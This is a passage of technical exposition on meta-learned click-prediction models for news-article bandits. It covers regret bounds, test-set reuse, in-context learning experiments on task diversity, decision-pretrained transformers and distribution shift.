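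The site can also put a lower bound on the achievable loss by calculating the expected loss of someone who knows each article's true click rate. Even that person couldn't predict individual clicks, and no model that has to learn the rates can have a lower expected loss. But with the Beta distribution above and 500 visitors, even a perfect model's loss is more than 1 nat per row above this bound, because it has to learn the rates. Comparing a model's loss with the bound therefore can't show that its excess loss is below 1 nat per row, and the theorem needs less than 0.2. Estimating the lowest achievable loss from a fitted scaling curve depends on the curve having the right form.

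If the held-out tasks come with complete tables of responses, regret has no unknown floor. An engineer can run the program on each table and compare its reward with the best article's. If regret lies between 0 and 1, the engineer can estimate its average from 500 independent tasks with a margin of error of about 0.055, without using the regret theorem. But real tables are never complete, so the site has to simulate the missing responses, rely on past choices having been random, or try the program on live visitors.

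### Simulations with a known truth

In a simulation the experimenter chooses $p^*$, so the lowest achievable expected loss is known. The excess loss is the average of $\ln\left(p^*(\text{row})/\hat p(\text{row})\right)$ over simulated rows, which compares the model with the best possible model on the same rows. If the model's errors are small and evenly spread, the variance of this logarithm is about twice the excess loss. About 11,000 simulated rows would then be enough to measure an excess loss of 0.002 nats per row to within 0.001.

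Cai and colleagues tested decisions and uncertainty in a simulation where the true distribution was known. Half the actions succeed about 7% of the time on average, and the other half about 93%. Each action comes with two numbers that shift its success rate slightly but can't be used to tell which half it belongs to. No single Beta distribution matches the resulting distribution of success rates. They trained a small network on 2,500 actions, then ran 500 tasks with ten actions each. Thompson sampling with the true distribution had the lowest regret, and the network's was close. Methods restricted to simpler priors did worse than the network but better than UCB, a standard algorithm that favours actions whose averages could still be high.

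They also tested the network's uncertainty on 1,000 actions outside the training set. For each action, the network generated 250 rows from the two numbers alone, and they used the spread of the rows' averages to form an interval for the action's success rate. These intervals were about as wide as intervals from the true distribution and contained the true rate about as often. Models built on a single Beta distribution had much worse coverage, even after fitting. These results suggest that offline training brought the network close to $p^*$, although this $p^*$ is far simpler than the relation between headlines and clicks.

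Held-out loss does not measure how well a decision rule uses a model's predictions. Cai and colleagues used one trained network from this simulation to make decisions in five ways. The loss was the same each time, but the regret varied widely.

| Rule | Choice at each decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Highest predicted chance of success | Too little exploration |
| Epsilon-greedy | Greedy 90% of the time, random otherwise | Random choices continue however much it has learned |
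| One generated outcome | Highest single draw | Regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of decisions |
| Independent outcomes | Highest average of 500 separate draws of the next outcome | Much the same as greedy |
| Generated rows | Highest average over a row in which each draw depends on earlier ones | Close to the true distribution's regret |

A random action succeeds half the time here, while the best of ten nearly always succeeds. Choosing at random for a tenth of decisions therefore lowers the success rate by nearly 0.05.

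The same simulation gives some evidence on whether models should predict outcomes or the best action. The two kinds of model had similar regret with 2,500 training actions, but the outcome model had much lower regret with only 25. Cai and colleagues suggest that the name of the best action carries less information than the rewards, which also show how much better that action was than the others.

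### Real headlines with simulated clicks

For their news experiment, Cai and colleagues used the shifted click rates of the Microsoft articles as the true rates of a simulated site. Each of 500 tasks used ten of the 2,280 held-out articles. The methods that used headlines had the lowest regret, but they improved only modestly on Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, which uses neither headlines nor past articles. A linear model built on a network's predictions did poorly. Generating 500 future outcomes per article worked about as well as filling in whole rows and takes less computation.

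Cai and colleagues think this data set probably understates the value of headlines, and the way they prepared the data may be part of the reason. They centred the click rates at 50%, which is also what a uniform prior predicts at the start. With the raw rates, that prediction would be far too high for nearly every article. They also kept articles with as few as 100 impressions. At a true rate of 4%, the click rate measured from 100 impressions has a standard error of about two percentage points, so some of the differences between articles in the simulation are noise that can't be predicted from headlines.

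The intervals from all of their row-generating models contained the true rates of the held-out articles as often as they should. Coverage is easier to judge than log-loss because its ideal value is known. A 90% interval should contain the true rate 90% of the time, and 2,280 articles are enough to check this to within about one percentage point. But good coverage doesn't imply low excess loss. A model that saw only categories such as "sports" also had correct coverage, though its intervals were slightly wider than those of the models that read headlines.

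An *ensemble* of 50 networks, a common way to measure a model's uncertainty, had very poor coverage. Cai and colleagues explain that differences between the networks' predictions reflect only uncertainty about the average click rate of articles with a given headline. The program also needs an estimate of how far one article's click rate might be from that average.

Zhang and colleagues tested the version with visitor features in two settings, each with ten actions, 500 decisions per task and 500 tasks. One was fully synthetic. The other used real headlines but simulated clicks. Existing classifiers scored each headline for sentiment and formality, and a formula combined these scores with five visitor features and random coefficients to produce click probabilities. The headline experiment therefore tests whether a network can learn to extract the relevant information from a headline, but not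 whether real headlines predict real clicks.

In both settings, their method had much lower regret than three simpler rules using the same trained model, and than two linear methods that learned each task from scratch. However, it received the features of all 500 visitors at the start of each task, an advantage that a real site would not have.

Regret also depends on the benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced logistic rules for matching articles to visitors with rules based on decision trees, their program earned moderately more reward. The best-fitting rule, which is fitted to the whole table, improved by much more. The program's regret against the best rule of its own kind therefore rose, even though its decisions had improved.

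In an appendix, they compared prediction loss with regret by training models on different numbers of articles. Models trained on more articles tended to have lower held-out loss and lower regret, as their theorem would suggest. But they varied only the amount of data, so the result doesn't show that reducing loss in some other way would also lower regret. They also plotted loss rather than excess loss, so the comparison doesn't show how close the best model came to the lowest achievable loss.

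### Using the same test set many times

The test-set bound applies only if the held-out articles had no influence on the choice of model. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, warns that a test set is no longer a true test set once information from it reaches the person building the model. Cai and colleagues used the same 2,280 articles to choose training settings, decide when to stop training, and measure regret and coverage. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), researchers commonly tune and report results on the same labels, often because benchmark organisers withhold the official test labels.

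The effect is small if all the candidate models are fixed before anyone looks at the test results. For $t$ candidates, the union bound adds $\ln t$ to $\ln(1/\delta)$. Ten settings with 500 stopping points each give 5,000 candidates, which raises the margin for 2,280 articles from 0.026 to 0.050.

Test scores can overstate accuracy far more when someone sees each score before designing the next model. Suppose an analyst makes 500 models that guess at random whether each article will beat the median, and learns only each model's score on the 2,280 test articles. The analyst reverses the guesses of every model that scored below 50%, then combines all 500 by majority vote. The combined model gets about 65% right on the test set but will get 50% right on new articles. That gap is about 15 percentage points, while the margin for 500 models fixed in advance would have been only 4.5.

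In practice, researchers have found much less overfitting than this. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers had reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's test set. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the ranking of models changed very little when Recht and colleagues tested them on newly collected images. Error rates did change, but *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes evidence that the change came from differences in how the two test sets were made.

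Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a cleaner test. Entrants see their scores on one test set throughout and adjust their models accordingly, while the organisers hold back a second set from the same distribution. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of results in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings and found that in about 60% of runs, the search never replaced a setting with one that did worse on fresh data.

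Some of the reasons for this may not apply to clicks. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* shows that a test set is harder to exploit when there are many possible labels, and a click has only two. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* proposes a measure that would also apply to clicks. The measure is the length of the shortest description of a model that would satisfy an expert whose knowledge of the field stops when the test set appeared. Only choices that the test results could have influenced add to this length, so a standard network with two or three tuned settings has a short description.

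The evidence also doesn't rule out small effects. A competition in which entrants overfitted by 0.001 would count as having no substantial overfitting, but an error of 0.001 nats is more than twice the regret threshold. A news site can avoid this overfitting by testing each new model on articles published since the last test and using the old test articles only to choose settings. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends this approach for a series of benchmarks.

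### Which tasks the result covers

A held-out test measures performance only on tasks that are exchangeable (statistically interchangeable) with the held-out ones. If readers' interests change next month, the measured loss and its margin will not reflect the change.

How the held-out articles are chosen determines which new articles are exchangeable with them. Cai and colleagues chose theirs at random, so one report of a football match could have been in the training set and another in the test set. A model could then do well on the second report because it had learned how readers responded to the first. For a match played after training, it would have no earlier report to learn from. The clicks were also simulated to follow the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment can't show what happens when those assumptions fail.

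Even if the articles are exchangeable, the margin of 0.026 applies only to the average over all articles. If one article in a hundred is about an election, the held-out set contains about 23 election stories, and the margin for those alone is about 0.26.

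## Controlled experiments on the number and variety of training tasks

A held-out test measures how well one trained model does on new tasks, but not how many training tasks it needed or what it learned from them. Researchers have studied those questions with invented tasks, because they can generate as many as they like and calculate the best possible predictions. For several simple families of tasks, models trained on thousands of different tasks solved new ones nearly as well as an exact formula, while models trained on a few dozen did well only on the tasks they had seen. The number of training tasks required depends on the family, the size of the model and the length of training.

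### Two exact answers to compare with

The experimenter draws $M$ tasks from a chosen distribution, trains a model only on data from those tasks, and then tests it on new tasks from the same distribution. Every training sequence contains fresh data, so the model can't succeed by memorising individual outcomes, and only the number of distinct tasks is limited.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compare such models with two ideal predictors that apply Bayes' rule to different priors. The *memorising predictor* gives equal probability to each of the $M$ training tasks and none to any other, and no predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. The *generalising predictor* uses the distribution from which the experimenter drew the tasks as its prior, so it is the best possible predictor for new tasks.

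Suppose a model is trained on two articles, with click rates of 2% and 6%, and then tested on a new article with a rate of 10%. After 50 clicks from 500 visitors, the memorising predictor gives almost no weight to 2% and predicts 6%, and it will never predict a higher rate, however many visitors click. If click rates follow the Beta distribution used earlier, with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=48$, the generalising predictor gives $(2+50)/(50+500)$, or about 9.5%.

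### A threshold in linear regression

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$, which determines how an output depends on eight inputs:

$$y = w\cdot x+\varepsilon.$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.25. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, receives up to 16 input-output pairs from one task and predicts each output from the pairs before it.

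Both ideal predictors have formulas here. The memorising predictor estimates $w$ as a weighted average of the $M$ training lists $w^{(i)}$, with more weight on those that fit the pairs seen so far:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\left(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\right)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The generalising predictor is *ridge regression*, a version of least squares that pulls the estimate towards zero:

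$$\hat w=\left(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

Each row of $X$ holds the inputs of one pair, and $y$ lists the outputs.

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on 128 million sequences for each number of training tasks, $M$. With up to about 64 tasks, the model's error matched the memorising predictor's, which was the lowest possible on the training tasks but far higher than ridge regression's on new tasks. With more tasks, the model's predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and its error on new tasks was much lower than the memorising predictor's.

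They then gave the model more sequences from the same tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra sequences brought the model closer to the memorising predictor, which is the optimum for its training data. Above the threshold, extra sequences brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though they came from the same limited set of tasks.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether imprecise memory of the training tasks could explain this result, since it would spread the model's predictions over similar tasks. They blurred the memorising predictor, choosing the amount of blur that gave the best results on new tasks, but the trained model still did better.

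The threshold depended on the size of the model. A model with four layers and half the width had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this model deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the eight-layer model had no effect. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

The threshold also rose with the number of inputs, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 inputs to $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32. A model that relied on similar past tasks would have needed far more, because the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the transformer had apparently learned a procedure that works for any $w$.

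### Whether more training brings memorisation back

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute part of this account. They trained transformers on linear regression, classification, and predicting the type of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. For intermediate numbers of tasks, the models resembled the generalising predictor early in training and the memorising predictor later.

Their explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat a model's output as a weighted average of the two ideal predictors, with the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising given by

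$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K.$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $\Delta K$ is the penalty for its greater complexity, since it must store every task. Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs the loss term, so the model tends towards the simpler, general solution. The loss term grows with training and can eventually exceed the penalty.

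In linear regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the models' predictions on average, after three constants were fitted to those predictions. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorisation takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. When there are so many tasks that the two predictors nearly agree, $\Delta L$ is close to zero and memorisation may never take over.

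The two studies disagree about what happens above the threshold. When Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller model for four times as long, the threshold stayed the same and models above it kept moving towards ridge regression. In the urn problem, Wurgaft and colleagues found that even models trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorisation. Both results may be correct, because the experiments used different families of tasks. But if a large number of tasks only delays memorisation, a model that passes a test on new tasks could fail it after further training.

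*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) may reconcile them by proposing two thresholds in the number of training tasks. The lower one depends on speed, because memorisation takes longer with more tasks, while the part of the network that handles new tasks takes about the same time to form. The upper one probably comes from the network's limited capacity to store and retrieve separate tasks. On this account, a model could eventually memorise the tasks if their number fell between the thresholds, but could not store enough of them above the upper one.

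Raventós and colleagues found a higher threshold for their larger model, which fits the fact that a larger model can store more tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also found more memorisation in wider models. For a news site with a fixed archive, switching to a larger network could therefore make memorisation more likely, unless that network starts with useful knowledge from other text.

### What the training loss conceals

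The memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so an engineer who looks only at training loss will prefer it. But training loss can be misleading. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a model in which training loss falls steadily whatever the number of training tasks, while the loss on new tasks falls if there are many training tasks and rises if there are few.

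Performance on training tasks can fall even as a model gets better at new ones. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) increased the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total number of training prompts the same. This narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new tasks for both of the learning methods it compared. One of them, a kernel method, did better on new tasks but worse on the training tasks.

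Memorisation is easier for a model trained on a news site's past articles than for the models in the regression experiments. A regression model has to work out from the data which task it faces, whereas a headline identifies a past article before the first visitor arrives. A large network could therefore memorise each article's click rate and recall it from the headline. This would hardly show in the training loss, because with the click rates assumed earlier, knowing each article's exact rate lowers the loss by only about 0.002 nats per visitor.

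The excess loss on new articles can be much larger. If a new headline resembles an old one with a rate of 6%, and the model keeps predicting 6% when the true rate is 10%, its excess loss is about 6 nats over 500 visitors.

### Learning to classify unfamiliar images

Models can learn to handle new tasks even when the problem has no known formula. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues generated each task from the MNIST digits by applying a random linear transformation to the images and shuffling the ten labels. The transformer received a series of labelled images from one task and predicted the label of the next image, with its weights fixed.

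The model behaved in three different ways as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, it gave good answers immediately on tasks it had seen, and further examples didn't help, as with a click model that looks up old headlines. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it faced, but still failed on new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned new tasks from their examples.

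The last kind of model, trained only on tasks made from handwritten digits, also worked on other sets of images. The table compares its accuracy after 99 examples with that of a network trained from scratch on the same examples by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Images in the test | Transformer | Gradient descent from scratch |
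|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

A model trained on clothing did no better on clothing than the one trained on digits. The scrambling probably helped the digit-trained model, because it removes the shapes that distinguish digits from clothing, so the model has to rely on the labelled examples. The low scores on the last two sets are hard to interpret, since gradient descent also did little better than guessing with so few examples.

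The type of network also mattered. An LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has seen into a fixed-size memory, classified only 25.4% of the digits correctly. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the earlier data a network can still access when it makes a prediction.

In these experiments, the models memorised before they generalised, the reverse of the order Wurgaft and colleagues describe. An engineer therefore can't assume that stopping training early will preserve the general solution.

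### Tasks outside the training region

In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead trained models on only part of the range of tasks. Each task was a linear function of ten inputs, defined by a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training tasks all lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction, while the test tasks covered every direction.

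When the angle was below about 120°, the models did well only on directions inside the training region. Above that, they did about equally well on all directions, including the one opposite the centre of the region. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°.

The excluded region is smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, directions within 120° of a fixed one make up about 94% of the total, and those within 135° make up more than 99%. Training therefore covered nearly all directions, and the models generalised to the remaining few per cent. But the most distant test tasks were 60° from the nearest training task, so the models weren't just copying close neighbours. Models trained only on directions within 45° of the fixed one, less than 1% of the total, also showed some ability outside that region.

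An exact Bayesian predictor with the training region as its prior could not have generalised beyond that region, because it gives no probability to directions outside it and its estimate always stays inside. The transformers generalised further because they departed from the optimum for their training tasks. This departure can make predictions less accurate on tasks inside the region. When only a few examples were available, models with narrow training regions beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside those regions, because their narrower assumptions were correct there.

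Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying both the number of tasks and the width of the training region. Some models failed on all new tasks, some succeeded only inside the training region, and some succeeded everywhere. Training on many similar tasks was not enough for a model to succeed everywhere. For a news site, ten thousand sports headlines may prepare a model for political news less well than a smaller but more varied archive.

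All of these tasks were linear, so one procedure could solve them all. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) combined different families of functions. One model was trained on linear functions of 20 inputs, where half the functions used all 20 inputs and half used only two. Given 16 examples of a new function, it predicted about as well as models trained only on that function's type. A model trained only on two-input functions did poorly on those that used all 20, although both types are linear.

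Another model was trained on straight lines and sine waves. It predicted well when its examples came from either family. When they came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated but erratic if both contributed substantially. Its predictions were also much worse for waves whose frequencies were extremely rare in training. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that the model could choose among the families it had trained on but couldn't reliably combine them.

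These results may differ from those of Goddard and colleagues because of what the new tasks required. A procedure that fits lines in most directions also fits lines in the remaining ones. Fitting a line plus a wave requires estimating both parts together, which no training task required. The number of training tasks matters less if none of them requires the procedure needed for a new task.

### Models trained to make decisions

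Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which predicts the best action from the history of a task. They trained it on *bandit problems*, where the learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Each problem had five actions, with average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

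The model's regret over 500 decisions on new problems was about the same as that of Thompson sampling and UCB. It remained low when the rewards were noisier or less noisy than in training. In another experiment, the actions shared a hidden linear structure, so the reward from one gave information about the others. The training histories came from a version of Thompson sampling that did not use this structure, but the trained model did much better than that algorithm and nearly matched one that was given the structure in advance.

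The same study included a navigation task in a dark room of 100 squares, where the agent earns rewards only at an unknown goal. The model was trained on 80 of the possible goals and tested on the other 20. Given data from random movements that had earned an average reward of 1.1, it earned 61.5. Eighty training tasks were enough here, whereas the regression experiments needed thousands, but most of the new goals were probably close to a training goal.

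Lee and colleagues also prove a regret guarantee, but it assumes that training has already made the model's predictions exactly right.

A model's choices can lead to histories unlike those in its training data. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adding the model's own histories to the training set. For the first 50 rounds of training, a fixed rule generates all the histories. For the next 80, the current model generates two-thirds of them and the rule generates the rest. The training set has to change during training because the model generates different histories as it learns.

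Training improved with this mixture. In tasks of up to about 50 or 100 decisions, the resulting models had much lower regret than UCB or Thompson sampling, mainly because they explored less. Those algorithms are designed to perform well in the long run, so they can explore too much in a short task.

However, the method needs the outcome of every action the model chooses during training. Wang and colleagues could generate these outcomes because they had simulated the tasks. A news site would have to simulate any outcomes missing from its records, or let a partly trained model choose articles for real visitors.

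### Predicting rewards when the actions change

In *Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning*, Mukherjee, Hanna and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict rewards, which removes the need to know the best action in each past task. The model trains on histories collected by ordinary bandit algorithms. At each step it predicts the reward of every action, and training compares the prediction for the chosen action with the reward it earned. Once trained, the model either takes the action with the highest predicted reward or chooses at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher predicted rewards.

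This model had lower regret than the Decision-Pretrained Transformer when the best actions in the training tasks were known only approximately. It also matched algorithms that were given the relationship between the rewards. Its advantage came from relations between actions that persist across tasks. For example, if actions 1 and 4 tend to give high rewards in the same tasks, a high reward from action 1 is a reason to try action 4.

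The model handled a few new actions, but when new actions broke the shared structure during both training and testing, it learned neither the structure nor how to explore. This failure is relevant to news, where each day's articles are new actions. Learning that "action 4" did well yesterday doesn't help if today's fourth article is about something else. A click model has to use the text of the headlines to find whatever the tasks have in common.

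### Unfamiliar games

In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2024) tested much larger differences between tasks, using two collections of computer games, MiniHack and Procgen. In each collection, they trained a transformer on expert play in 12 games and tested it on four others. One Procgen model learned from games such as *Bigfish*, where the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. Its test games included *Ninja*, where the player jumps between ledges and avoids bombs.

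Before playing a new game, the model received up to seven recordings of an expert playing it. Its score generally rose with the number of recordings. In MiniHack, the model also did better than a program that copied the expert's action whenever the same situation occurred, so the model could apply the recordings to situations they didn't contain.

The format of the training data mattered. In a preliminary MiniHack test, a model whose training sequences each contained several complete episodes scored 0.780 on a new game when given one expert recording. A model trained on single episodes scored −0.323 with the same recording. Both had trained on 100,000 levels of one game, so the number of levels does not explain the difference.

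A site that trains on fragments of click histories could have a similar problem, because the model would get little training in using a long history. But these experiments don't test exploration, because the expert recordings already show how to play well. A site has no recording of an expert choosing among today's new articles.

Four new games are also too few to estimate average performance over a distribution of games. Even if they were independent draws with scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 0.61 at 95% confidence. Adding levels of the same games would not reduce this margin.

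### Language models in bandit problems

Researchers have also given bandit problems to general language models, which learned mainly from text rather than from a known set of decision tasks. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) cites two such studies. *Can large language models explore in-context?*, by Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), examines whether these models can gather information by trying actions with uncertain outcomes. *EVOLvE*, by Nie and colleagues, covers how to evaluate and improve the models' exploration.

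An experimenter can choose the click rates in such a test and compare the model's choices with those of Thompson sampling, but can't control how many bandit problems the training text contained. The text may also have explained the standard algorithms, so the model could score well by applying one of them to familiar-looking numbers. A good score therefore wouldn't show how well the model would learn about unfamiliar headlines. Such tests measure how a particular model performs with a particular prompt, but they can't determine how many training tasks are needed.

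### Applying the results to headlines

Experiments with invented tasks can establish cause and effect, because the experimenter changes the number of tasks and holds everything else fixed. They show that training can find a general solution even when a memorising solution has a lower training loss. This is encouraging for the missing step in the regret theorems, but it doesn't show how many articles a site needs.

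The regression results are a poor guide to whether the 9,122 articles on which Cai and colleagues trained were enough. The eight-layer regression model was still below its threshold at 16,384 tasks, but in Cai and colleagues' simulated problem a network needed only 2,500 actions to come close to the true distribution. The relation between headlines and clicks depends on facts about the world and on readers' tastes, so it may have no general solution as simple as the short formulas that solve the regression and simulated problems.

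Even a close match to the exact answer in these experiments may not be close enough for the regret theorem. In the regression problem, suppose a model's average squared error is 0.001 above the best possible. This would be hard to see on a chart, since the noise alone contributes 0.25. If each prediction is the centre of a normal distribution with the same variance as the noise, the excess loss is 0.002 nats per prediction, five times the theorem's threshold of 0.0004 nats.

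A site can still use part of the experimental design on its own records. It could train the same network on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 articles and test each version on new articles and on new visitors to the training articles. If predictions for the first few visitors are much better on the training articles, the network has probably memorised their click rates. If that difference shrinks as the number of training articles grows, the added articles are helping the network predict from new headlines.

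## When new tasks differ from past ones

Regret depends on the model's excess loss on tomorrow's articles, but a site can only test the model on past ones, so it needs to know how much larger the excess loss could become. Accuracy on past articles limits the excess loss on new ones if only the mix of familiar kinds of article changes, but not if readers start to respond differently to the same headlines.

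### A different mix of familiar articles

Suppose each headline reveals the article's type, such as sport or politics. Type $k$ made up a share $q_k$ of past articles and makes up a share $r_k$ of new ones, and the model's excess loss on a row of that type is $e_k$. If no type becomes more than $C$ times as common, $r_k$ is at most $Cq_k$. Excess loss is a KL divergence, so no $e_k$ is negative, and

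$$\sum_k r_k e_k\;\le\;C\sum_k q_k e_k.$$

The excess loss therefore grows at most $C$-fold. The regret penalty is proportional to its square root, so it grows at most $\sqrt C$-fold.

For example, election stories might rise from 1% of articles to 10% before a vote, so $C$ is 10. If the past excess loss was 0.002 nats per row, the penalty with ten articles was 0.1. It can now reach 0.32, but only if election stories accounted for all of the past excess loss. If the model predicts election stories as well as everything else, the penalty doesn't change.

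Rare types carry the most risk, because a type with a 1% share can become 100 times as common. A type that never appeared in the records has no finite $C$, so the argument gives no limit. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten data sets for testing models under realistic changes, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call the first case, a new mix of familiar groups, *subpopulation shift* and the second, groups absent from the training data, *domain generalisation*.

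### A changed link between headlines and clicks

The reweighting argument assumes that a given headline still draws the same response. Suppose headlines about a programme always had a click rate of 2%, and the model learned this perfectly. The programme then becomes popular and the rate rises to 6%. A model that kept predicting 2% would have an excess loss of about 13 nats over 500 visitors. Its excess loss on past tasks was zero, so no multiple of it can bound the new loss.

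Statisticians call a change in the inputs an *X-shift* and a change in the link between inputs and outcomes a *Y|X-shift*. The second kind often comes from something missing from the records. The programme's popularity wasn't in the headline, which hardly mattered until that popularity changed.

The best-known bound that covers both kinds of shift is due to Ben-David and colleagues in 2010. It concerns a yes-or-no model $h$, which might predict whether an article will beat the median. In the form given by *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), it reads

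$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\beta.$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ is the error rate on the source $S$ (past articles) and $\epsilon_T$ is the error rate on the target $T$ (new ones). Any two models in the class $\mathcal H$ disagree at some rate on past headlines and at some rate on new ones. Half the divergence is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of models. The last term, $\beta$, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single model in the class achieves.

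The proof uses a triangle inequality for errors, which *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) also uses to extend the bound. Let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\beta$. On new articles, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new articles is at most their rate on past articles plus half the divergence. On past articles, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

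An extreme case shows that $\beta$ matters most. Suppose the headlines stay the same but successes and failures are swapped. The divergence is zero because the headlines haven't changed. But a model with an error rate of 20% on past articles has one of 80% on new ones, and the two rates add up to 1 for every model, so $\beta$ is 1. The bound is correct only because of $\beta$, but calculating $\beta$ requires the outcomes on new articles, and a site that already had those could test its model on them.

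*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) likewise states that if $\beta$ is too large, a model trained on the source can never be approximately correct on the target.

The divergence is easier to estimate, since it needs only headlines. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the estimate essentially comes from the error of the best classifier at telling source examples from target examples. This fails for large networks, because a network that can fit random labels can also separate any two finite sets of different headlines, even if both come from the same distribution. The estimated divergence is then as large as possible, and the bound is vacuous. The site must also choose its model before it sees tomorrow's headlines, which the estimate needs. Even a tight bound on classification error would not limit the excess log-loss that the regret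 theorems use.

### When prediction recovers and decisions don't

A change in the link does limited damage to a predictor that gave the new link some probability in advance. Suppose 99.9% of past quizzes had a click rate of 25% and 0.1% had a rate of 75%, and a Bayesian predictor starts with these probabilities. Readers' tastes then change, and every new quiz has a rate of 75%.

The predictor's probability for any row of outcomes is at least 0.001 times the probability under the 75% rate. Its total log-loss can therefore exceed that of someone who knew about the change by at most

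$$\ln\frac{1}{0.001}\approx 6.9\text{ nats}.$$

This limit applies to the whole row, however long it is, so it averages 0.014 nats per outcome over 500 visitors and 0.0007 over 10,000. If the predictor sees how every visitor responds to the quiz, each visitor who clicks triples the odds of the higher rate, and each visitor who doesn't click divides them by three. On average, the predictor considers the two rates equally likely after about 13 visitors.

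A program that chooses what to show may never collect those 13 responses. Suppose its only other article has a known click rate of 50%. With Thompson sampling, the program at first shows the quiz to one visitor in a thousand. On 61% of days with 500 visitors, it never shows the quiz and loses a quarter of a click per visitor. Its average regret is therefore at least 0.15 clicks per visitor. A program that always followed the highest predicted rate would never show the quiz, no matter how many visitors there were.

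In the safe-and-risky example from Cai and colleagues, the prior got worse as the day got longer. Here the prior stays the same however long the day is, so Thompson sampling would find the quiz in a long enough day, but a news site needs it to do so before the article is out of date.

The starting probability makes a large difference. If the predictor had given the higher rate a 10% chance, its extra log-loss would have been at most 2.3 nats, and the program would almost certainly have tried the quiz within the first 50 visitors. A model that keeps some probability for unusual outcomes can therefore score slightly worse on past records but make much better decisions after a change.

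### How much accuracy falls on real data

Koh and colleagues trained standard models on each of their ten data sets and measured how much worse the models did after a shift. The table gives six of the results.

| Task | Setting after the shift | Comparison score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Completing computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |
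| Finding wheat heads in photographs | New locations | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Identifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

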